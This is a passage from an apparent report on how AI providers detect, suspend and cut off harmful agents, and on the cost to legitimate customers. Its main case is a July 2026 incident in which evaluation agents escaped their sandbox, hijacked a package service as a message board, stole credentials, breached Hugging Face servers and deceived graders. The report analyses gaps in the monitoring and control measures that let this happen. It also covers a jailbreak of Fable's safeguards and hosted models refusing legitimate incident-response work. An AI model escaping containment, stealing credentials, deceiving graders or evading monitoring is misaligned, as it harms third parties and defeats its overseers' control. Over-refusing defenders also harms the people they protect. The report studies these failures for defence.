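"Currently deployable" also means only that at least one major provider has a commercial version in use. The paper considers twelve kinds of adversary, which differ in resources and role. It rates the off switch as adequate against two, partly effective against five and inadequate against two, and the other three don't apply. Of all 20 measures, 13 are adequate against users with few resources and three are adequate against users with a state's resources.

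These ratings are one researcher's judgments. A second person independently rated how ready seven of the measures were and agreed exactly on five. That agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't test the ratings against a real attack.

### What allows a provider to act, and what requires it to

A provider's authority to cut off a customer comes mainly from their contract. Customers accept a usage policy and terms of service when they open an account, and the provider can enforce them without going to court. Anthropic's listed reasons for a ban include repeatedly violating its usage policy, breaching its terms and creating an account from an unsupported location. It bases warnings on violations across a customer's entire API account, so a violation in one project could count against the others.

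The contract lets the provider choose whether to cut off a customer, but the law sometimes requires it. US sanctions generally prohibit American companies from providing services to people and organisations on the government's blocked list, so an American provider that discovers such a customer has to stop serving it. A court can also order a provider to close an account. Both duties depend on a legal finding about a particular customer, and neither requires the provider to look for harmful agents.

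Most AI laws regulate model developers and rarely address individual customers. *Beyond Training* notes that the rules it surveys apply once a model's training exceeds a certain amount of computing, and that none sets a similar threshold for the model's use. Under the EU AI Act, for example, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to pose systemic risk.

Once a model is in that category, however, Article 55 of the Act requires its provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that arise from the model's use. A provider that knowingly let a group keep using its model to attack power stations might breach this duty. But the Act doesn't specify when to close an account, and a scammer's agent would rarely create a risk on the scale that Article 55 addresses.

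The same article also requires providers to report serious incidents. Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply. The code gives signatories two days to make a first report after learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The reporting duty doesn't require a provider to close the account, and it still applies if the provider does.

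The code also gives examples of ways to reduce risk, such as monitoring inputs and outputs or limiting API access to vetted users. A provider could satisfy the code with a mixture of these and has no general obligation to cut off everyone it suspects. The European Commission can also ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, but that would affect every customer in the EU who uses it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes a similar distinction. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These incidents include a catastrophe the model helped cause, or a loss of control that kills or injures someone. Most fraud and harassment by agents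 would fall well outside this category.

The California law could still make a termination policy binding. Large developers have to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and the state can seek up to $1 million each time they violate it. A developer whose framework promises to suspend customers under certain conditions could face a penalty for failing to do so.

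## How long harmful agents run before they are stopped

The damage a harmful agent does depends partly on its exposure time, the period between its first harmful action and its last. When a provider ends that period, it has three parts:

exposure time = time to detect + time to decide + time for the cut-off to take effect

Detection ends when an alert reaches a person or system that can act on it, the decision ends when someone orders a stop, and the cut-off ends when the provider has served the agent's last request. The deleted Google keys that kept working for a median of about 16 minutes lengthened only the cut-off. Programs that the agent has left on a victim's machine can keep doing harm after the cut-off.

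Few published cases include all three times. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is documented in the most detail, because both the victim and the provider have published timelines.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The attacking agents were taking ExploitGym, an 898-task test of whether a model can write working exploits for software flaws. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it ran the test without the classifiers that normally block hacking, to measure the most its models could do. An unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part.

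The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments with no direct internet access, but they could reach Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. No model has ever solved 198 of the tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that were stuck looked for the answers and guessed that Hugging Face might store them.

OpenAI had several earlier warnings. In May, agents in training runs learned to leave each other notes in Artifactory and to use it to fetch web pages, and an internal team noticed some of this. On 27 June, a security tool reported a scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

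The agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory on 4 July. Responders then found that agents had gained administrator control of it, so OpenAI rebuilt the service and blocked the routes the agents had used. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July, and an agent reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July, 02:28 | First attacker action that Hugging Face later recovered |
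| 10 July, 09:41 | Agents share 14 working Hugging Face user tokens, found in a public dataset |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A specially made dataset causes a Hugging Face production server to reveal its configuration |
| 11 July, 05:04 | Agents post production credentials on their message board |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a production server |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download private source code |
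| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations |

The agents ran code on 41 production servers and took four private code repositories. They controlled the servers through a script that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. If OpenAI had cut off the models, the script would have kept checking, but no agent would have written new commands. Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found the only customer content the agents accessed was the ExploitGym solutions, which were stored in five datasets.

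Hugging Face ended the attack by cutting off the agents' access, which Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates to 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts, but doesn't give the time of the first alert. The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekend response had been a weakness.

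Hugging Face first tried to reconstruct the attack with hosted models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, and says the analysis took hours rather than the days it would usually take.

OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Three days later, while investigating the alert about its own systems, it found stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked for help revoking them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them, which was how OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same.

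### Where OpenAI lost time

OpenAI received the alert that led it to stop the runs more than ten days after the first recovered action against Hugging Face, and that alert concerned different activity. Measured from the scan on 27 June, however, detection was quick, but OpenAI was slow to decide to stop the runs. The scan came about a day after agents had taken control of Artifactory and two weeks before they entered Hugging Face's production systems.

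OpenAI's network monitoring therefore worked at least some of the time. But OpenAI did not routinely monitor the models' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. It had concentrated this monitoring on its employees' use of coding agents and had not extended it to most research work. The agents often described their attempts to deceive the automated graders explicitly, so monitoring could have found many of these attempts. The company also says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise in early July how significant the message board was.

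After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI's responders took 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the runs. During that time, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. They also took full control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs, an agent solved the evaluation's actual challenge.

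The cut-off took even longer to complete. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, then found another version running on 29 July. OpenAI doesn't say that this version did any harm. Even a company that controls every machine can overlook a copy of its own model, and an API provider has less information when it looks for a customer's other accounts.

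### How much an agent can do in half an hour

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the attack from logs that the agents left on an outside sandbox. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the reconstruction's totals of about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters over 107.8 hours, an average of 163 actions an hour, or about 82 every 30 minutes.

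The agents took between 1,130 actions a day (on 13 July) and 7,677 (on 11 July), according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. On 11 July, the day they entered production, they averaged 320 actions an hour.

These figures cover only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, and they include submissions to the evaluation as well as attack commands. They also combine the work of many agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), based on a total of six days spent at OpenAI, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Stopping one agent would have made little difference, because the others had access to the same stolen credentials.

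An average also gives little idea of when the most serious harm happens. On 11 July, only 26 minutes after the first leak of Hugging Face's configuration, the agents had posted its production credentials where other agents could use them. After that, Hugging Face had to replace the credentials as well as close the original security hole.

### Why customer traffic is different

OpenAI was both provider and operator, so it didn't need to identify an account or worry that a malicious operator would return under another name, and no contract prevented it from keeping or reading the transcripts. Without these advantages, a provider might take longer to stop a customer's agent.

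Ten days is probably not a typical detection time for customer traffic, because customers' requests normally pass through classifiers that were switched off for ExploitGym. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe. In tests after the incident, it found that using the instructions and harness from its commercial products could make its models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It also says that a second model, which reviews risky tool calls in its coding product, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session it tested. OpenAI ran these tests itself, on attacks it already knew about.

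A failure like the one on 27 June could probably happen with customer traffic too. A network scan was unsurprising during a hacking test, so the responders had an innocent explanation for it. A provider faces the same difficulty when a customer approved for security work starts scanning a network.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since expanded its chain-of-thought monitoring and connected it to an alert system. The company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the paged teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

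If both periods last as long as allowed, an agent can work for an hour after the monitor first detects it. At the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, it would take about 163 actions in that hour, or 320 at the pace of the attack's busiest day.

The rule still relies on staff responding when paged. OpenAI is working on a system that would automatically terminate an evaluation if they don't respond within a short, unspecified time. It is also developing a way to halt all evaluations of a given type at once, which would help when hundreds of agents share what they have stolen.

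Under this rule, uncertainty leads to a pause, whereas in June staff kept the evaluation running while they lacked a strong enough reason to stop it. If the rule had applied on 19 July, and the alert had paged someone immediately, OpenAI would have paused the agents by 12:33, more than two hours before they read the 956 secrets. If staff had started deciding at the first leak on 11 July, their decision could have come four minutes too late to keep the credentials off the message board, but it would still have come almost eleven hours before the agents ran their first command on a production server.

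It's less clear that the rule would have changed the outcome on 27 June. That alert was correct, and the responders roughly understood what the agents were doing but thought it was acceptable. Responders could make the same mistake under the new rule if they treat "this is only an evaluation" as proof of a false alarm. OpenAI is also writing criteria for when staff must escalate an alert. These include unauthorised coordination between agents, so they should cover what happened in June.

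OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If "breached" refers to the first leak from production, the page would have come before 04:38 on 10 July. The claim is plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned about cheating. But it rests on OpenAI's own retrospective test, and OpenAI says that hindsight helped it improve its detection of the behaviour involved. OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate, which matters because a monitor that paged the team about every hacking evaluation would have caught this one too, but the team would soon have learned to ignore it.

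The 30-minute rule covers OpenAI's internal work. Pausing an evaluation delays its researchers' work, but pausing a customer's agent could halt a business. OpenAI's usual deadline for organisations that repeatedly make high-risk GPT-5 requests is seven days.

### Fast break-ins and long campaigns

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report shows how quickly agents run by customers, or on customers' stolen keys, can do harm. Anthropic suspects that several criminals, whom it calls GTG-50014, belong to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. In one intrusion, they went from one developer's stolen access token to control of the victim's whole cloud environment in about three hours.

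If a provider took an hour to notify staff and reach a decision, as OpenAI's limits allow, its monitoring would have to detect such an attack within two hours to prevent the takeover. A daily review would fall within those three hours only about one time in eight.

GTG-50014 also used an AI key stolen from one of its victims for roughly three weeks. The attackers used it to compromise a French retail chain, probe an identity platform and continue an attack on a non-profit. One of them also used it to develop an online shop for stolen payment cards. Three weeks was ample time for further break-ins, since the cloud takeover took only about three hours.

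However, the comparison is weak evidence of how quickly Anthropic noticed. The two figures come from different parts of the group's activity, and Anthropic doesn't say when it first suspected the key or who ended its use. The owner may have replaced the key, or the attackers may have stopped using it. Anthropic may also have known about the misuse for part of the three weeks while it was still investigating.

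A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 companies, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. At a steady pace, each half hour of delay in stopping the agents would have let them copy about 31 more sets.

GTG-50020, a financially motivated attacker that targeted AI companies, repeated one successful method against roughly thirty of them in about four days, or about one every three hours. A provider that stopped the campaign after a day would have spared most of those companies.

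Espionage can cause harm over a much longer period. GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its agents tested its malware against security products, and when one detected it, they altered, rebuilt and retested the malware until it escaped detection. The group then put the new version on servers, ready for use against victims.

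Anthropic's written account of the group gives no start date, end date or duration, so it doesn't support the reported figure of 130 days for this loop. The figure is still possible, because the cases in the report span nine months. For a loop of this kind, the number of rebuilds would be more informative than the duration. Each rebuild gives the group malware that security products don't yet recognise, and those copies keep working after the provider has cut off the agents that made them.

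Anthropic also describes stopping one operation "early", meaning before it could build a real audience. A French advertising agency used Claude to write for about 70 fake news sites, which had published at least 8,913 articles by the time Anthropic intervened. The network had probably been running for months, since the agency registered the sites' domains in mid-2025 and the report covers disruptions from December 2025 onwards.

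### Known durations

The table lists time active separately from time to detect because an attacker can keep working after the provider notices, or stop before anyone notices.

| Case | Time active | Time to detect | Time from alert to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's response to the July intrusion | 107.8 hours of recovered actions | Under three days from the first production leak | Unknown |
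| OpenAI's response, counted from the 27 June alert | At least 23 days, with a break in early July | About a day after agents took over Artifactory | 22 days |
| OpenAI's response, counted from the 19 July alert | As above | Ten days after the first recovered action against Hugging Face | 5 hours 34 minutes to begin |
| GTG-50014, cloud takeover | About 3 hours to gain full control | Not stated | Not stated |
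| GTG-50014, stolen AI key | About 3 weeks | Not stated | Not stated |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliate, token theft | About 34 hours | Not stated | Not stated |
| GTG-50020, attacks on AI companies | About 4 days | Not stated | Not stated |
| GTG-20006, malware loop | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| GTG-10007, search for flaws in network equipment | At least a month | Not stated | Not stated |
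| Political hacker using stolen keys | About a month | Not stated | Not stated |
| GTG-1002 | Not stated | Not stated | Bans throughout a ten-day investigation |

The only detection times come from an incident in which the provider accidentally attacked another company and then had to explain itself publicly. In cases involving its customers' agents, Anthropic reports how fast the attackers worked but not how fast it responded.

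The cases are not a representative sample either. Anthropic chose them because they were notable or novel, so they may have lasted longer than ordinary misuse. But the table can't include agents that nobody has caught, and the longest-running agents are the most likely to be missing.

### What providers would have to publish

OpenAI's timeline of the July incident records many events to the minute, so a provider can clearly produce this kind of information when it wants to. To judge a provider's usual speed, outsiders would need the same measurements across all its serious cases:

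- **The time of each step.** These are the first prohibited request, the first automated flag, the first review by a person, the decision to stop, and the last request served. For batches and hosted agents, the last step would be the end of the final job.
- **The slow cases as well as the median.** If half of all cases end within an hour but one in ten lasts a month, the median hides the campaigns that matter most. Separate figures for hacking, fraud and other harms would also help, since three hours may be too slow for a cloud takeover and perfectly adequate for a network of fake news sites.
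- **The number of requests served after the first flag.** Two agents can both run for an hour, but one may make ten requests and the other thousands.
- **Who noticed first.** Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after outside investigators sent it a tip. A fast response to tips is useful, but it says nothing about how long the provider would have taken without one.
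- **The share of stops that it later reversed.** A provider could cut its response time to almost nothing by suspending every account that its classifiers flagged, at great cost to honest customers.
- **Results from planted agents.** A provider could let trusted testers run agents that imitate attackers, without warning its monitoring staff, and measure how long each one lasts. It would know exactly when every test began and could count those it never caught.

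After the Hugging Face incident, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked developers to disclose which models were involved, which safeguards were active and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, according to The Decoder. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts sooner. Those facts could include the times of the first flag and the last request, which a provider can read from its logs.

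## The cost to legitimate customers

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. The table compares the counts in Anthropic's July report (Anthropic, 2026) with those in the January edition. The percentages are calculated from those counts.

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
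| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Reversals as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Neither percentage is the false-positive rate, which is the share of legitimate accounts that a provider wrongly bans. To calculate it, an outsider would need to know how many legitimate accounts exist and how many of them Anthropic banned by mistake, but the company publishes neither number.

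The number of reversed bans is a poor measure of mistaken bans because more than 96% of bans led to no appeal. Some of the people who didn't appeal had probably opened accounts in bulk for spam and could easily open more. Others may have been honest users who gave up or went to a competitor. Reviewers can also reject a valid appeal or reinstate a customer who did break a rule.

If the only innocent users were those who won their appeals, Anthropic wrongly banned 42,000 accounts in six months, or about 230 a day. If users who never appealed were innocent as often as those who did, the number would be about 1.2 million. The true number is probably well below 1.2 million, since innocent users have more reason to appeal.

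Appeals succeeded about three times as often in 2026 as in late 2025. People appealed about 3.5% of bans in both periods, so a change in the appeal rate doesn't explain the rise. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become better at spotting mistakes.

The totals also cover all of Anthropic's products and every reason for a ban, including use from an unsupported country. Anthropic doesn't report API customers separately, so the figures are of little use for estimating how often it wrongly stops an agent. It also doesn't explain whether suspending a company with 60 users adds one or 60 to the total.

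### A company loses its accounts

On Friday 17 April 2026, Anthropic suspended Belo, an Argentine financial technology company with more than 60 Claude accounts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026), the only explanation was an apparently automated email saying that Belo had broken the usage policy. It didn't identify the rule or the conduct. To appeal, Belo had to fill in a Google Form.

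Patricio Molina, a Belo executive, complained publicly that staff had lost their integrations (connections between Claude and other software), skills (reusable instructions for particular tasks) and conversation histories, or at best had them "on indefinite hold" (Business Today, 2026). He also said that more than 60 people had lost a tool fundamental to their work (NDTV).

Anthropic restored access after about 15 hours. Business Today attributes the explanation, "It was a false positive", to Anthropic, but Tom's Hardware doesn't say who gave it. Neither outlet reports what triggered the suspension. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also covers the case, but an AI system wrote the summary, so it adds little independent evidence.

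Tom's Hardware couldn't tell whether Anthropic reversed the decision on its own initiative or because of the bad publicity. If publicity prompted the reversal, a small company that got no press coverage might have waited much longer.

The reports describe staff losing a work tool but mention no harm to Belo's own customers. A business whose product runs on the API could lose more. Suppose a travel company's booking agent depends on Claude. If Anthropic suspends the company's account partway through a booking, the traveller could end up with a flight but no hotel. The traveller never had a contract with Anthropic and may not know that the agent used Claude.

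If the suspension lasted weeks, the travel company would have to move to another model. Its engineers would need to adapt the instructions, reconnect the tools and test whether the new model handled refunds correctly. They might also have to recover work stored with the old provider. Anthropic lets banned users export their data but may restrict what they can export, depending on the violation. Exported conversations would be useful as records but wouldn't restore the connection to the booking system.

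Other customers have described longer interruptions, although their accounts are unverified. In alpinisme's *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an employee of an agricultural technology company says that about 70 users woke up to suspension emails. Each email invited its recipient to appeal individually, so the employee first searched their own recent activity for a cause. The employee and their colleagues realised that Anthropic had suspended the whole organisation only when they compared notes on Slack. Their administrators had received no warning either, and more than a day later the company was still waiting for a reply.

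According to the same employee, the company's API keys kept working and incurring charges while its administrators were locked out. If so, the suspension stopped the staff from using Claude but left any agents running, with nobody at the company able to supervise the account. That would be nearly the opposite of what a provider should want when it suspects a harmful agent.

A suspension can also stop a victim of key theft from investigating the theft. In *What if Gmail went down for 7+ days*, a post on Google's developer forum, an online retailer says someone apparently compromised one of its keys. The retailer deleted all the project's keys and completed the security checks, but Google kept the project locked. The project contained the retailer's internal operations system, so the lock disrupted its business. The retailer also couldn't read the logs it needed to find out what the thief had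 done.

### Google's restrictions on OpenClaw users

Providers also cut off customers for reasons that have little to do with harm. In February 2026, Google restricted subscribers who had been using its Gemini models through OpenClaw, the free software for running AI agents that MJ Rathbun's operator had used. Many had used OAuth, a system that lets one program use a person's login to another service, to connect OpenClaw to Antigravity, Google's AI coding platform. Their agents could then use Gemini through a subscription instead of a paid API key.

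The Indian Express (2026) reports that affected users said the restrictions came without warning or explanation, and some said they had also lost linked services such as Gmail. Varun Mohan, who worked on Antigravity at Google, wrote that a "massive increase in malicious usage" had badly degraded the service for other users. He said Google had needed a quick way to shut off people who weren't using the product as intended. He acknowledged that some of them hadn't known they were breaking the terms, and promised them a way to regain access.

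The reasons Mohan gave were limited capacity and fairness to other subscribers, although his word "malicious" suggests a response to attackers. An agent that works all night can use far more computing power than a person typing on the same subscription. Google has a legitimate interest in preventing that, and its other customers benefit if the service stays fast. But the agents might have been doing harmless tasks, such as sorting email or checking people in for flights.

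One way to tell commercial enforcement from harm prevention is to ask whether the provider would accept the same requests through a permitted, paid route. It would presumably accept an agent that sorts email if the owner paid for an API key, but it should refuse to help an agent break into a hospital however much the owner paid. Some cases involve both, because a flood of requests can break the terms and make the service unusable for everyone else. Even then, slowing the accounts would have reduced the load without cutting anyone off.

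Anthropic had changed its consumer terms a week earlier to prohibit using subscription logins in outside tools, including OpenClaw. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, called Google's response "draconian" and said Anthropic instead contacted him about problems. He was about to join OpenAI, a competitor of both companies, so he wasn't a neutral judge. Still, his comparison suggests that a provider can talk to a tool's developer before enforcing the same rule, at least when the developer is easy to find.

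### The Fable 5 suspension

The largest interruption of 2026 began with a government order. On 12 June, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the less restricted version. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, including the Americans whom the order didn't cover. Its other models remained available.

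The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

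If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable did little to keep this ability from attackers, since they could get the same help elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they cover only one reported technique. The government may still have had reason to worry about what a better jailbreak might unlock.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so some of the disruption to customers continued after the suspension ended.

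Few businesses can have come to depend on Fable in the three days before it was suspended, and those that did could move their work to an older Claude model. The suspension probably damaged customers' confidence more than their work. Fortune (2026) reported that European businesses were unsettled to learn that a foreign government could cut off systems they used every day, without warning or appeal. Fortune also suggested that the administration's hostility to Anthropic might have motivated the order more than concern about foreign use.

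Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the government's letter gave no specific details of its national security concern. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants the process to be transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Belo had asked Anthropic for much the same thing two months earlier. Anthropic's objection to an unexplained order makes it hard for the company to defend suspending its own customers without explanation.

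### When defenders look like attackers

Hosted models refused to help Hugging Face's responders after the July attack because investigating an intrusion involves many of the same materials as carrying one out. Hugging Face says the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

Fortune (2026) identifies those models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". By then Fable was running with the stricter classifier that Anthropic had added to end the June suspension, although there is no evidence that this classifier caused the refusals. When Fable's classifiers block a request, Anthropic normally sends it to Opus 4.8 instead. This helps a programmer whose debugging question looks suspicious, but it would have helped responders less if Opus also refused their work.

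Because some harmful requests closely resemble harmless ones, Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block a margin of requests that it knew were probably benign. It made that margin much larger for Fable than in any previous launch. The classifiers also block an ambiguous category that includes requests to find vulnerabilities, which defenders make all the time.

This may be a reasonable choice for a model that hundreds of millions of people can use. But it is hard on the people who protect others from attack. When the model refuses to help them, an intruder may take more of a company's data every hour, so they are less able to wait a day than a novelist whose question about poisons is refused. A responder who keeps resubmitting attack commands might also trigger enough warnings to get the whole account suspended.

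Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. OpenAI confirms that the responders were already using open-source models for this work when the two companies connected their investigations. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside Hugging Face. The company advises other defenders to have a suitable model ready before an incident, but says its experience isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

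Vetted-access programmes are meant to spare defenders this trouble. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. A large software company with a permanent security team can apply for access and test the model well before an attack. But a regional hospital may not think about access until it finds an intruder, and approval that took even a few days would come too late.

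Vetting a company also requires the provider to trust the people in it, and an employee or a thief can misuse an approved account. A programme that admitted every small business would be much harder to police than one with a few dozen partners. SANS, which trains security professionals, advises that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." This suits companies that can afford the hardware and staff to run a capable model, but many small defenders can't.

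### Making mistakes less costly

A mistaken suspension does the least harm when it affects only one user. If one Belo employee's conversation had triggered the suspension, Anthropic could have paused that person's account and left about 60 others working. A provider can do this only if it knows which user made the request, so honest businesses have a good reason to label each user's requests.

Warnings help customers who can fix the problem, but they also alert attackers. Providers can avoid some of this trade-off by blocking the suspicious requests immediately and giving the customer a few days to explain before suspending everything else.

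A useful notice would give the customer the account or key involved, the time of the activity and the rule it appeared to break. With that information, Belo could have checked whether an employee had misused Claude or someone had stolen a login. Providers have reason to withhold some details, since an attacker could use a precise explanation to avoid the detector. But naming a key and a broad category, such as malware development, reveals much less than disclosing the classifier's score or the phrase that triggered it.

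Human review before a suspension would catch many mistakes, especially because even accurate detectors produce mostly false alarms when harmful accounts are rare, but the number of accounts makes this difficult. Spending ten minutes on each of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans would take 1.9 million hours, or about 2,100 people working full-time for six months. Reviewing only the 398,000 appeals at the same rate would take about 74 people over the same period.

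A provider could require a person to approve suspensions only for established organisations, where a mistake would do the most damage. This would add a modest amount of work, because far fewer organisations than individuals have accounts, and a company that has paid its bills for two years is easy to tell apart from an account opened an hour ago. Reviewers would have to be available at weekends, though, or attackers would soon learn to operate then.

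Appeals are the last chance to correct a mistaken ban, and they help less the longer they take. Anthropic warns on its support page that replies are taking longer than normal. Some commenters on Belo's case claimed to have been trying the same form for months. Those complaints are unverified, and some may come from people who deserved their bans, but Anthropic could answer them by publishing how long appeals take.

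Molina concluded, "Never put all your eggs in one basket." A second provider would keep some work going, but only if it offers a different developer's model. During the Fable suspension, a customer of Anthropic's API would have gained nothing by switching to Fable on AWS or Google Cloud, because Anthropic had to withdraw it there too. An open-weight model on the customer's own machines offers more independence, but the customer has to buy the hardware and may get weaker results.

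A company also has to test its backup model, which may misuse a tool that the old one handled well, and repeat those tests whenever the agent changes. This work is sensible if customers depend on the agent every hour, but probably excessive if the company uses it to draft a monthly newsletter.

### Acting fast on incomplete evidence

Providers argue that they can't wait for proof. The attackers who took over a company's cloud systems in about three hours would have finished before a customer had time to answer an email. Attackers also lie about having permission, so asking them to explain themselves may achieve nothing. Their victims have no contract with the provider and can't object while it deliberates.

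The argument for suspending an account before reviewing it is strong when a wrongful suspension costs little to reverse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaving a harmful agent running during a review would cost its victims $1 million, while wrongly suspending an honest business for 15 hours would cost it $20,000. Suspending first would then do less damage on average if the chance that the agent is harmful exceeds about 2%.

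Suppose the appeal takes 15 days and the honest business keeps losing money at the same rate. The wrongful suspension would cost it $480,000, and the provider would need to be at least 32% sure before suspending. So a provider that wants to act on weak evidence should invest in fast appeals. It currently has limited reason to do so, because the customer bears most of the cost of a slow appeal.

Customers also object to who makes the decision. The provider writes the rules, investigates suspected violations, imposes penalties and hears appeals, and it may also compete with the customer. Courts separate some of these roles because people tend to judge their own mistakes poorly, and because a powerful accuser can use a minor offence as a pretext. A business that loses access to a model may have only a web form and whatever remedies its contract allows, whereas a business that loses its electricity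 supply can usually complain to a regulator.

Providers can reply that customers agreed to the terms and can go elsewhere. This is fair if a comparable model is available and easy to switch to. It's less convincing when a company has spent a year building its product around one model, or when only one or two providers sell a model strong enough for the job.

### OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI's dispute with Cursor is an example of a cut-off where nobody claims there is an emergency. Cursor is a coding tool that offers models from several companies. The rocket company SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, bought Cursor in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November, about eleven weeks later, and would provide no new models in the meantime.

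OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It cites Twitter's breach of a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and Musk's admission under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI doesn't accuse Cursor itself of any violation. The contract gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after the change of owner, so it would have lost that option if it had waited to see how SpaceX behaved.

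These are plausible reasons for concern, but OpenAI and xAI also compete, and Musk had recently sued OpenAI. Cursor co-founder Michael Truell said his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure" for its business (The Indian Express, *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*, 2026). He also said OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, so Cursor itself could have survived the loss.

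Developers who relied on those models could have entered their own OpenAI keys in Cursor and paid OpenAI directly. But according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), this wouldn't have covered autocomplete, background agents or automations. A developer with an agent that fixed bugs overnight would have needed another model or another tool for it.

The law would have given these customers little help. Since September 2025, EU rules have let cloud customers switch providers on two months' notice and move their data within 30 days. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that these rules don't protect a customer whose provider ends the service. Nobody has settled whether they cover model APIs.

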